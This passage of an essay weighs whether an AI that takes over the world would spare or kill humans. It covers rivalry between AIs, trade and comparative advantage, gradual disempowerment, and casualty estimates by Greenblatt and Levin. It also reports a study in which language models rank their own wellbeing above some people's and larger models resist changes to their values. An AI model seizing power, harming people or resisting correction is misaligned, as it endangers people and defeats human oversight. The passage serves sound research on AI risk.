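Even a few days could matter in such a conflict. As the previous section showed, a delay that makes almost no difference to AIs as a group can still leave one of them behind a rival, and the faster they grow, the shorter that delay can be. If two AIs each double their machines every month and one pauses for two days to spare people some harm, the other ends up with 4.7% more machines. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat in which each side loses forces at a rate proportional to the size of the other side. Under that model, if the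 two AIs fight to the finish, the larger force wipes out the smaller and still has 30% of its machines left.

A two-day pause that barely sets back the AIs as a group could therefore cause one of them to lose everything. An AI that cares slightly about people might then refuse to pause, even though it would gladly pause if it had no rivals.

Christiano's other dangers, in the same reply to Soares, are these:

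- Weak AI systems might kill a lot of people during a takeover, perhaps because they can't otherwise be sure that people aren't a threat.
- AI systems might have preferences that conflict with our survival for reasons other than a general appetite for resources. They might be impatient, for example, or dislike people.
- An AI might not care about people at all and kill them incidentally for resources.

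He considers the last of these possible but the least likely, and doesn't rank the first two. He says the danger from weak AIs is basically the same as that from rivalry. In both cases an AI is fighting somebody about as strong as itself, so small advantages that would hardly matter in the long run could decide whether it wins.

Soares replied that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI could pull far ahead within days, there might be little time for a race, but people would then be in the power of an AI that might be indifferent to them.

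### Would many AIs be safer than one?

Karnofsky thinks AIs with different goals could hold one another in check, but says that counting on it would make him "very nervous". Developers in different places might use similar training methods and end up with AIs that share dangerous goals. Even AIs with different goals might cooperate against people and divide up the world afterwards. They might find it easier to verify and enforce agreements with one another than with us.

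Greenblatt points out that with more rogue AIs, it becomes more likely that at least one would benefit from killing huge numbers of people. If there were 20 such systems and each had an independent 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit is 64%. The chances wouldn't be independent if the systems had all had similar training. If the systems were very similar, the figure could be much closer to 5%, but if they did turn out to be dangerous, they might all be on the same side.

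Having many AIs could help people in some ways. An AI that already faced a dozen powerful rivals would have less reason to worry about people building one more. Each AI might also hesitate to attack people if the others would treat the attack as a warning about its intentions. Legal rights, or anything else that reduces what an AI loses when others overrule it, could make conflict less attractive to all of them.

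On balance, many indifferent AIs seem more dangerous to people than one that has already won. A single winner can safely wait a month, and guarding people takes almost none of its resources. AIs that don't trust one another can't safely wait, and each may see people who work in a rival's factories or maintain its power supply as part of that rival's strength. A balance of power might stop the AIs from destroying one another, but it wouldn't protect people unless at least one strong AI had a reason to defend them. An indifferent AI could have such a reason if people were useful to it.

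## Would people be worth more alive, as workers and trading partners?

A dairy farmer who gives his cows' welfare no weight still feeds them because he sells their milk. In the notation used earlier, C, what he would lose by sparing them, is negative because he would be poorer without the herd. An indifferent AI would keep people alive for the same reason if their work were worth more to it than anything else it could do with the resources they use.

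### Why we don't trade with ants

Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, disputes a common reply to people who suggest that a powerful AI might trade with us, which is that we don't trade with ants. The reply implies that ants have nothing we want, or that we could simply take it. Grace thinks this is wrong, because ants could clean out pipes, dig tunnels for cables or check inside walls for smoke, and we can't get most of that work by force.

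Ants' labour would also be cheap. A single ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs about $3 worth of sugar a day. Grace allows $5, to tempt them away from foraging. A human cleaner, by comparison, costs about $35 an hour. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, Grace estimates that a colony could carry off 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

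Grace argues that nobody hires ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and because an ant may not have the memory to keep a bargain. If ants could understand an offer of a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. An AI could talk to us, so it wouldn't have this problem.

Grace seems right that a gap in power doesn't rule out trade. But the ants in her example are also attractive because nobody can build a good substitute, a robot that small, as cheaply. She accepts that AI systems will probably do everything people do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. She doesn't expect this to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and thinks we might keep some niche jobs for a while. Even people with no useful skills could offer to get out of the way. That offer is worth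 something to an AI only if pushing them aside would take more effort than asking, and people who moved would need somewhere else to live.

In his MIRI essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky points out that even if Bernard Arnault valued your cookie at more than $77, he wouldn't pay you $77 for it if he could buy a substitute for less from someone else.

### Worse at everything and still worth hiring

A worker can be worth hiring even if the employer is better at the job. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, the ability to produce something while giving up less of other goods than someone else would. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

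| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Buns forgone for each hot dog | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Hours worked without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours worked with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. In the six hours Freedonia spends making 10 hot dogs, it could have made 22.5 buns. Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make 10 hot dogs, so it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, each country ends up with what it wanted, Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog would leave both better off.

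Noah Smith applies this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he reposted with clarifications two years later. He grants that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but points out that computing power will always be limited. In his example, an hour's medical appointment is worth $1,000 if an AI is the doctor and $200 if a person is. The computing power needed for the AI's appointment could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and hire the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

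Smith doesn't think cheaper computing would change this. As AI became more abundant, society would grow richer and find more valuable uses for it, so diverting it to see patients would still be a waste.

But people's pay depends on the cost of adding more computing power. Because the AI does five times as much medical work per hour, nobody would pay the human more for an hour of her work than a fifth of the price of an hour of AI time. If that price is $2,000, she can earn the full $200 that her work is worth. If anyone can add another hour of AI time for $50, she can earn at most $10. She can't live on that pay, even though her comparative advantage is no smaller than before.

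Smith acknowledges that if people could turn more energy directly into more computing, it might make economic sense to starve human beings to run more AI. He doubts that energy will be the main limit, because the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years. That is a reasonable expectation for an industry run by people, but a superintelligence that designed and built its own factories might well avoid those rising costs.

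*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a blogger's reply to Smith, lists several things the simple theory leaves out. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it, and jobs may change faster than people can retrain. People may also waste valuable materials. This last point seems to me the most serious, because it can make a worker's contribution negative. If a worker turns $100 of copper into $90 of wiring, her employer loses money even if she works for nothing. The hot-dog example can't show this, because labour is its only input.

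Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive the profits. He worries that AI might come to own factories itself, so he did not intend his essay as reassurance about an AI that no one controls.

### Five a day against fifty

Freedonia and Sylvania are both better off trading than having nothing to do with each other. The example leaves out a third possibility, that Freedonia invades.

Suppose a person's labour is worth 5 a day to an AI, and the land and energy that keep her alive would be worth 50 a day if the AI used them for machines. Let k be the amount the AI would lose per day by taking them from her, including any damage she does in resisting.

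| What the AI does | What it gains per day |
|---|---|
| Ignores her | 0 |
| Trades with her | 5 |
| Takes her land and energy | 50 − k |

Trading beats ignoring her, just as the theory predicts. But taking beats trading unless k is more than 45.

Most of the cost of taking comes at the beginning, so taking is more attractive to an AI that plans far ahead. If a war cost the AI 100,000 for each person it dispossessed and nothing afterwards, it would take a little over six years for the AI to be better off than if it had traded, so an AI that cared only about the next five years would trade.

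The figures of 5 and 50 are invented, but a rough calculation shows that the second could easily be larger. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm yields perhaps 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so that area could supply 20 kilowatts, enough to run more than a dozen of today's leading AI chips. Leaving aside the cost of the chips and panels, the AI would gain by leaving a person that land only if she were worth more to it than a dozen chips running software far cleverer than she is. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison about the European settlement of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land.

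People could also lose their land without anybody breaking the law. A Sylvanian makes 10 hot dogs in a ten-hour day, which she can sell for at most 22.5 buns. If she eats 10 buns a day, she has at most 12.5 left for rent. If Freedonia's machines could earn 50 buns a day on the same plot, her landlord could charge 50, and she would have to leave even though she still had a comparative advantage in hot dogs.

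Smith mentions similar cases among people. Farming businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for sale may have worsened a famine that killed millions.

If the Sylvanian owned the plot, she could charge the rent of 50 buns herself and stop making hot dogs. Owning it would then protect her better than her work, as long as somebody enforced her title.

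### What happened to the horses

The horse is the usual example of a worker that people stopped keeping once machines could replace it. American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the tractor. By 1958 they had fewer than 3.4 million, as Csorba, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, reported in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959). The number of horses fell faster away from farms, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

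Farm horses could still pull as well as before, but each one ate the crops from about three acres a year, and a farmer with a tractor could use those acres to grow food for people. The cropland that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

Comparative advantage did leave horses some work, but not enough to make them worth feeding. In 1956, farmers still used them to pull light equipment such as planters and cultivators. But two-thirds of the farms that worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days that year, and the animals had to be fed every day.

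Many unwanted horses and mules became pet food. In 1952, the peak year, federally inspected plants slaughtered more than 357,000 of them for animal food, about 40% of that year's fall in numbers. In 1940 the share was only 6%, so most of the earlier decline presumably came from owners breeding too few foals to replace the animals that died, rather than from slaughter.

People could avoid what happened to horses when tractors replaced them, because people can learn new kinds of work, own the machines that replace them and make the laws that decide who may use the land. Smith expects most governments to limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before letting their citizens starve. He now presents his essay as a case for some legal limit on how much land and energy data centres can take.

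This is a good answer to the comparison with horses, but it now relies on politics instead of economics, as *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out. It also assumes that governments can enforce their laws. A system that could defeat every government would pay the tax only if it had some other reason to.

### While the machines still need people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. Thousands of engineers run the factories that make its chips, and people constantly repair the power stations and grids that supply its electricity. Until machines can do all this work, even an indifferent AI has a strong reason to keep at least some people alive.

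People might become more valuable for a while as automation advances. If robots did 99% of the jobs in making chips and nobody did the other 1%, there would be no chips, so the last human workers could demand high wages. Smith discusses a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which human labour keeps complementing machines until the machines take over the final tasks. Wages then collapse suddenly, though not to zero. High wages might therefore be a poor guide to how long people will be needed.

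People could also lose influence over their work before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that human workers will compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Those teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

The AI will stop depending on people when machines can run its whole supply chain without human help, from mining ore to repairing the robots that mine it. Nobody knows when that will be possible, but developers have a reason to work towards it even if no AI prompts them, because robots that can do those jobs would be very profitable.

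Most people might lose this protection much sooner, since an AI could depend on some people without depending on everyone. If it needed 50 million workers, including those who fed and housed the others, that would be about one person in 160. Slave owners mistreated people they depended on, so being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either.

The AI's behaviour during this period would also be weak evidence of what it would do later. A system that expected to be self-sufficient in five years would have good reason to be helpful until then, whether or not it cared about people.

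### Institutions that stop needing people

People could lose their power in a similar way without any AI planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that markets and governments serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't function without people. Voting and choosing what to buy also help, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human labour matters more than most people realise, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without it.

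We already rely on markets, a powerful system that is indifferent to our welfare. This mostly works because the system's output depends on us as workers and customers. Shops sell coffee because people will pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.

States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Suppose a government cares only about revenue, and each dollar it spends on schools brings in $1.50 in taxes from better-paid workers. It will build schools. If machines later produce nearly everything and the taxes come from the machines' owners, schools will bring in almost nothing and the government will close them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which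 can give their citizens less attention because they don't need to tax them.

Competition would push companies and countries to replace people with machines. Companies that insisted on human managers would lose business to those that didn't, and a country that kept people in charge of its army might fall behind its rivals. People would have less reason to train for jobs that machines were about to take, which would make the machines harder to do without.

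For a time, people might be richer than ever while their share of the economy shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. By then, food might be unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

Culture could also lose a safeguard. In the past, ideas ruinous enough to their followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves, a movement hostile to human life could survive without human followers.

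The state could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They write that the process could end in human extinction and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, makes several objections to this argument. People who stop earning wages can still own shares and land. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. Competition between huge numbers of AI copies might also push their wages down to the cost of running them.

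According to the notes, a few people would probably end up with nearly all the power. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the states that host them. If their AI systems were honest and did what they asked, these people would get plenty of warning before losing control, and they are few enough to make a deal. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite reliable AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

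The notes also suggest that a slow problem leaves time to respond with AI's help. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later defence of the argument, replies that people tend to trust one institution to correct another, such as states to regulate markets or culture to influence states. Each answer sounds reasonable, but all of these institutions would come to need people less at the same time, and whichever one had to correct the others would be under extra strain.

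I think the notes are right that Kulveit and colleagues haven't shown how the last few owners would lose control of obedient machines. But billions of people own almost no capital, and without the usefulness that used to protect them, they would depend on the owners' goodwill. The notes' argument also applies only to AI that does what its owners want, so it gives no reason to feel safe with a powerful AI that is indifferent to the owners too.

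Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as developing by its own logic while society merely adjusts. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as organised opposition. He argues that people act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and so make it fail. The prospect of very advanced AI might therefore cause major conflict before the AI exists.

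Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička seems right that this makes the outcome sound too certain, since people have often fought over new technology and sometimes changed its course. But strikes and tax revolts put pressure on institutions that need workers and taxpayers, so the opposition he expects would have to come while machines still depended on people.

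## Would a very small amount of concern be enough, and how likely is it?

Tractors took over almost all the work that farm horses did, but millions of horses are still alive. According to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, they survive because some people care about them and enjoy having them around. He accepts that an AI with the same attitude to people wouldn't kill them, but he doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI.

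Even slight concern for people could be enough to change the outcome, because by Christiano's and Greenblatt's figures, keeping people alive would probably take a billionth of an AI's resources or less.

### Why complete indifference might be unusual

Paul Christiano thinks it would be surprising if a mind didn't care about people at all. He points out that human societies spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things they barely care about. In another exchange with Soares, he says people would together devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker creatures want, even creatures that could never repay or threaten them. A millionth of the world's annual output is about $100 million, and some American animal charities each spend more than that per year.

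People also kill a great many cows. Christiano answers that they do it to get something they want, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. His claim is only about tiny levels of concern, enough to motivate a trivial effort but not a big sacrifice.

He expects something similar in AIs because preferences seem to form messily. Suppose an AI ends up with 1,000 separate preferences, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being a wish for people to survive. If those chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that the AI has at least one such wish. Training would be unlikely to remove a wish that weak, since it would hardly ever affect how well the AI did its work.

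The same calculation applies to unwelcome preferences. If each of the thousand preferences also had a one in 1,000 chance of being a wish to replace people with something more orderly, the AI would have a 63% chance of having at least one such wish. Christiano accepts that a tiny preference against our survival could matter as much as one in favour of it.

The evidence that intelligent minds care about the weak comes from a single species. A sceptic could say that Christiano singled out kindness only because humans have it, and that any species might assume its own quirks are common. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI was going to be kind, so he didn't choose kindness just because humans happen to have it.

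That answers the objection that the target was chosen after the fact, but the sample may still be biased. A species probably has to cooperate on a large scale before it can build an AI, and cooperation may be part of what made us kind. An AI doesn't have to go through that history. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents in our evolution, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks this list counts against Yudkowsky, since kindness can't be very rare if so many separate things can produce it. AIs are also shaped by influences that our evolution lacked, because developers train them to imitate people and reward them for being considerate.

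Christiano could accept a chance as low as 50% that an AI would care a little, but not one as low as 10%. Neither he nor Soares has a way to measure that chance.

### Concern for something close to us

Soares claims that making an AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", by which he means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. The claim is about concern that survives as the AI becomes extremely capable and reconsiders its own values. Soares thinks the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing, and that settling for a smaller amount of concern doesn't make this easier.

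In the formula G + w·H, H is how well people fare. Training might instead give an AI a small weight on something that usually goes along with H, such as how pleased people sound when they talk to it. While the AI can do little more than answer questions, the best way to please people is to help them. Once it can alter their brains, it might score higher by making them pleased by everything. If people as they are score 1 and altered people score 3, a larger weight on that score makes things worse for us.

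In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that wants to preserve humanity to a conservationist who would remove agonising parasites from nature if she could. She wants to preserve nature with some changes, and the AI might likewise want to change us.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that grants every human wish until somebody wishes for everyone to be destroyed. Another gives all animals nearly equal weight and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. A third moves everyone's mind into a simulated world, where the first person to master the controls becomes a permanent dictator. They present these as illustrations rather than predictions, and expect that an AI wouldn't get even this close to caring about us.

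Christiano thinks they make the target look narrower than it is. If people tried to help weaker creatures and found that the creatures hated the help, most would try something else. Helpers who weren't sure could leave the creatures alone. Soares replied that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start.

Whether a very small amount of concern would be enough depends a lot on what the AI cares about. If it cares about what people want, they can correct it by objecting. But if it cares about making people fit an idea of what they should be like, it may treat their objections as something else to change about them.

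Christiano seems to have the stronger case on bare survival, since several of the fates on the website leave people alive. Soares himself said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but warp them, rather than kill them. But people who hope that an AI's slight concern will save us presumably want to avoid being warped too.

### When a small weight gets nothing

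Even an AI that cares about the right thing might not act on that concern. Suppose a gardener has 1,000 flower beds and gets 10 points of pleasure from each bed of roses and 1 point from each bed of daisies. She likes daisies, but every bed of them takes the place of a bed of roses, so she plants roses in all 1,000 beds and no daisies.

She would plant some daisies if she tired of roses. If her pleasure in each flower grew with the logarithm of the number of beds planted with it, with the same weights of 10 and 1, she would plant about 909 beds of roses and 91 of daisies.

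An AI of the second kind that gave people a weight of one in a billion would set aside about a billionth of its resources for them, which is 20 galaxies on Ord's figures. An AI of the first kind would spare us only if it preferred an Earth with people on it to everything it could have instead. It could therefore kill us even if it preferred a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them. If sparing us delayed it by a month, it would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or perhaps 25 billion stars. That is a tiny share of the total but a great deal to give up for one small planet.

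When a reader raised this kind of objection, Greenblatt answered that he meant caring enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever the AI has, even if it turns out to be extremely rich, and not just a preference that breaks ties. He thinks this is a fairly natural way to care about someone. He says that even people who mostly judge actions by their total results probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

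His example suggests that people care about how the universe ends up arranged, but that most also object to killing those who already exist. An AI with that attitude might never create any humans, but it would have a reason not to harm the ones it found. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement would have no reason to favour us over whatever else it could make from the same matter.

### Greenblatt's estimate

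In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over and hold effectively all power, and estimates how many people would die. All his figures are judgements rather than measurements.

Greenblatt begins with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AIs might be impatient, racing one another, or never get round to it. He points out that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that take little effort but are unrelated to whatever else they are doing. A builder who would happily pay a dollar to move a toad out of a trench may not think of it on the day. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

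Greenblatt also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%. And the AIs might not want to expand quickly. Taking all this together, he arrives at his 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Slight concern helps much less against two other dangers. AIs might kill people to gain or keep power, and an AI that cares about us only slightly wouldn't risk losing a war for our sake. Greenblatt guesses that if expansion doesn't wipe people out, the takeover itself kills about 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. AIs might also actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. He puts the chance of extinction from this at 4%.

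The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of deaths is therefore

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or about half of everyone alive. Christiano's own guess is close to this, with about a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions.

Much of the estimate rests on the 85% figure, which combines the chance that the AI itself would care enough about people to spare them with the chance that somebody else would give the AI something in return for sparing them. When a reader asked, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be kind enough by itself at roughly 50%. Another reader thought there was at most a 10–15% chance of a small motive of any sort, and about a 1% chance of one coming from training.

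If each of these figures carries Greenblatt's 20% risk that a small motive isn't enough, the results are very different:

| Whose judgement | Chance of a small motive | Chance that it exists and is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, counting every reason | 85% | 68% |
| Greenblatt, counting only the AI's own concern | about 50% | about 40% |
| The sceptical reader, counting every reason | 10–15% | 8–12% |

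On the reader's figures, people would have little protection from industrial expansion, and a takeover would probably kill nearly everyone.

### Levin's estimate

John Clark Levin's estimates are also judgements. He expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people. In his overall forecast for AI, he gives a 29% chance to extinction or to an outcome in which only a tiny fraction of people survive, kept as if in a zoo. He gives an 8% chance to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance to it killing fewer than 1%.

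Levin and Greenblatt disagree most about whether a takeover would kill a large minority of people and leave the rest alive. Greenblatt thinks this is quite likely. Levin thinks it is unlikely, partly because he expects people to fight back. He argues that armies, hospitals and power grids keep the number of deaths down until they fail, after which deaths rise very fast. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers.

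The comparison with airliners isn't strong evidence, because other disasters kill a middling share of people. The Black Death probably killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. Levin's point about slight concern is better. For industry to kill billions as a side effect and spare the rest, an AI would have to care enough to avoid killing everyone but too little to avoid killing most people. He doubts that its concern would fall within such a narrow range.

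The two men also picture different kinds of AI. Greenblatt mostly imagines one that weighs a month's delay against distant galaxies. Levin notes that when current AIs defy people, they have often slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill people even if it lost a great deal by doing so, so people would not be protected by the fact that it would lose little by sparing them.

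Part of the gap may come from what Levin counts as a takeover. His figure of 89% deaths is exactly the average for his first two groups if about half of the people die in his middle group. He therefore seems to leave out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, whereas Greenblatt includes them. If a tenth of Levin's 63% were takeovers of that kind, his figure would fall to about 76%.

Greenblatt and Levin agree that the exact number shouldn't change what most people do about AI, because even a takeover that killed nobody would leave people without control of their future. Carl Shulman thinks the number matters because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thinks it would be deceptive to tell them that death is almost certain if it isn't.

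### Somebody else might pay

An AI that did not care about people at all might still spare them if somebody else rewarded it for doing so. It might one day meet aliens who valued human life and had something to offer in return. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who was watching how it treated people.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) discusses the idea in reply to Soares, who rejects it. The earliest version Matolcsi knows of is a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Nick Bostrom later discussed it briefly as "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence*.

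Suppose an AI thinks it has a one in 1,000 chance of being in such a test. Sparing people would delay it by a month and reduce what it could gain by one part in 60 billion. Even with no concern for people, it would do better to spare them if the reward for passing the test is worth more than about one part in 60 million of everything it could gain.

Soares objects that somebody would still have to pay the AI in something it valued. Anyone who could do that could buy many other things with the same resources, and he asks why they would choose us over "giant gold obelisks". He thinks it plausible that an AI would scan people's brains and later sell the scans to kind aliens. But he says most people would call this dying, and that it means relying on the aliens' compassion.

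The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes adds that the aliens would have to care about humans in particular. General kindness might not be enough, since they could spend the same resources on a trillion happy beings elsewhere. Greenblatt replies that only a tiny fraction of those able to make such an offer would need to be interested, provided they spent a reasonable share of what they had. The AI also has to care about what the aliens offer. An AI that cared only about the physical world outside any simulation might ignore the chance that it was in a test.

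Greenblatt guessed that about 60% of his case for a small motive came from such trades and 40% from the AI's own kindness. The 60% is a large share to base on aliens and simulators that nobody has observed.

### What language models say they value

Researchers can at least ask present AIs what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They also swapped the order of each pair, in case a model tended to pick the first option.

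They then gave each outcome x an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible. The chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap between the two values into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

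Larger models gave more consistent answers. A model contradicts itself if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the largest models did this less than 1% of the time. Their answers therefore seem to reflect a stable ranking, even if nobody intended it.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. When asked directly, the model may deny valuing people in one country above people in another.

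These results show prejudice and some selfishness, but not indifference. A model that trades ten American lives for one Japanese life gives positive weight to both. The larger models also tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, although a few capable models were exceptions.

How an AI's concern grows with the number of people may matter as much as how strong it is. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value GPT-4o placed on a number of lives, N, was close to a·ln(N) + b, so each tenfold increase added the same amount. An AI that valued everything this way would gain less and less from adding more of any one thing, which would leave some room for others. But if 99% of people died, it would still keep about 80% of the value, measured on a logarithmic scale from one person to eight billion. The experiment wasn't designed to predict choices about so many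 lives, but it shows how an AI could value human survival and still do little to protect most people.

The experiment measured stated preferences, and choosing option A in a hypothetical question has no consequences for the model. When models answered open questions in their own words, even the largest picked the option they had valued most only a little over 60% of the time. They may be even less consistent when they act.

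Further training can also change the answers. The researchers trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores may be weak evidence about later models.

### Would the concern last?

Soares doesn't think a language model's kind words are much evidence that it cares about people. They show that it knows how a caring person behaves, as an actor does when he plays a nurse convincingly. Developers reward models for sounding considerate, so a model that cares and one that has only learned to sound caring could give the same answers.

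Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It may be kind because kindness works well among the choices it has now. A superintelligence would have far more choices, including remaking the people it was supposed to be kind to, and nobody can test how a weaker system would behave with that power.

A model that resists changes to its values might keep whatever concern it has. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in what they valued. This resistance would help if the AI cared about people in the right way, but if it cared about something slightly different, the mistake would be harder to correct.

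Christiano finds one argument against lasting kindness in AI compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were much less clever than we are, and it has had little time to change it since. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so they could train away a concern that evolution would have left in place. He thinks this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training. Kindness probably wouldn't hurt the performance of an AI that answers customers' questions, but it might if the AI spends years learning to win wars or ruin competitors.

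*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate capability. It argues that people don't have to build AIs whose long-term aims would stay safe however hard the AIs pursued them. An AI that helps with safety research could have some strange preferences and never be in a position to act on them. This is a good reason to think people could work safely with imperfect AIs for a while, but it depends on keeping those AIs unable to act on such preferences, and a far more powerful AI would already be able to.

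## What happened when people were indifferent to weaker species and weaker peoples?

Nobody has seen how a superintelligence treats people it cares nothing about, so both sides of the argument draw on history. People have been far more powerful than other animals for thousands of years, and industrial societies have had a similar advantage over small groups of hunters and farmers. Schmidhuber points out that we haven't killed off the ants, while others cite gorillas or the peoples whom European settlers drove off their land.

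### Why species decline

Most wild species in trouble on land are in trouble because people wanted the land for something else. The *Global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2019), by the intergovernmental science panel IPBES, ranks five direct causes of damage to nature. The Ecosystem Services Partnership lists them in order as changes in the use of land and sea, direct exploitation (mostly fishing, hunting and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species. Direct exploitation was the largest cause at sea.

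Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues ranked the causes more formally in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022). They took studies that had each compared at least two of the five causes and ranked the causes by which usually did more damage. Comparing causes only within a study kept any of them from ranking high just because more scientists had studied it. Land and sea use again came first and exploitation second, but the small gap between them could be due to chance. Pollution moved up to third. Nearly 30% of the comparisons went against the overall order, so the ranking is a poor guide to any particular species.

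As of October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) had classed 48,646 of the 172,620 species on its Red List, or 28%, as threatened with extinction, according to NDTV's *New IUCN Red List Reveals 48,646 Species Now At Risk Of Extinction*. Down To Earth's *Global warming, deforestation driving ice-dependent species towards extinction, IUCN warns* reports that 61% of 1,360 newly reassessed bird species were declining, up from 44% in 2016, mainly because farming and heavy logging had destroyed or degraded their habitat. Farming affects 73% of threatened bird species and logging 50%, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Exploring global biodiversity issues tackled by IUCN*. These figures overlap because many species face several threats at once.

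People mostly harm weaker species and weaker peoples by taking things from them or as a side effect of doing something else. An indifferent AI could cause harm in the same ways. Even hunting can be indifferent, since a hunter may want venison without bearing the deer any ill will.

### Species that people wanted gone

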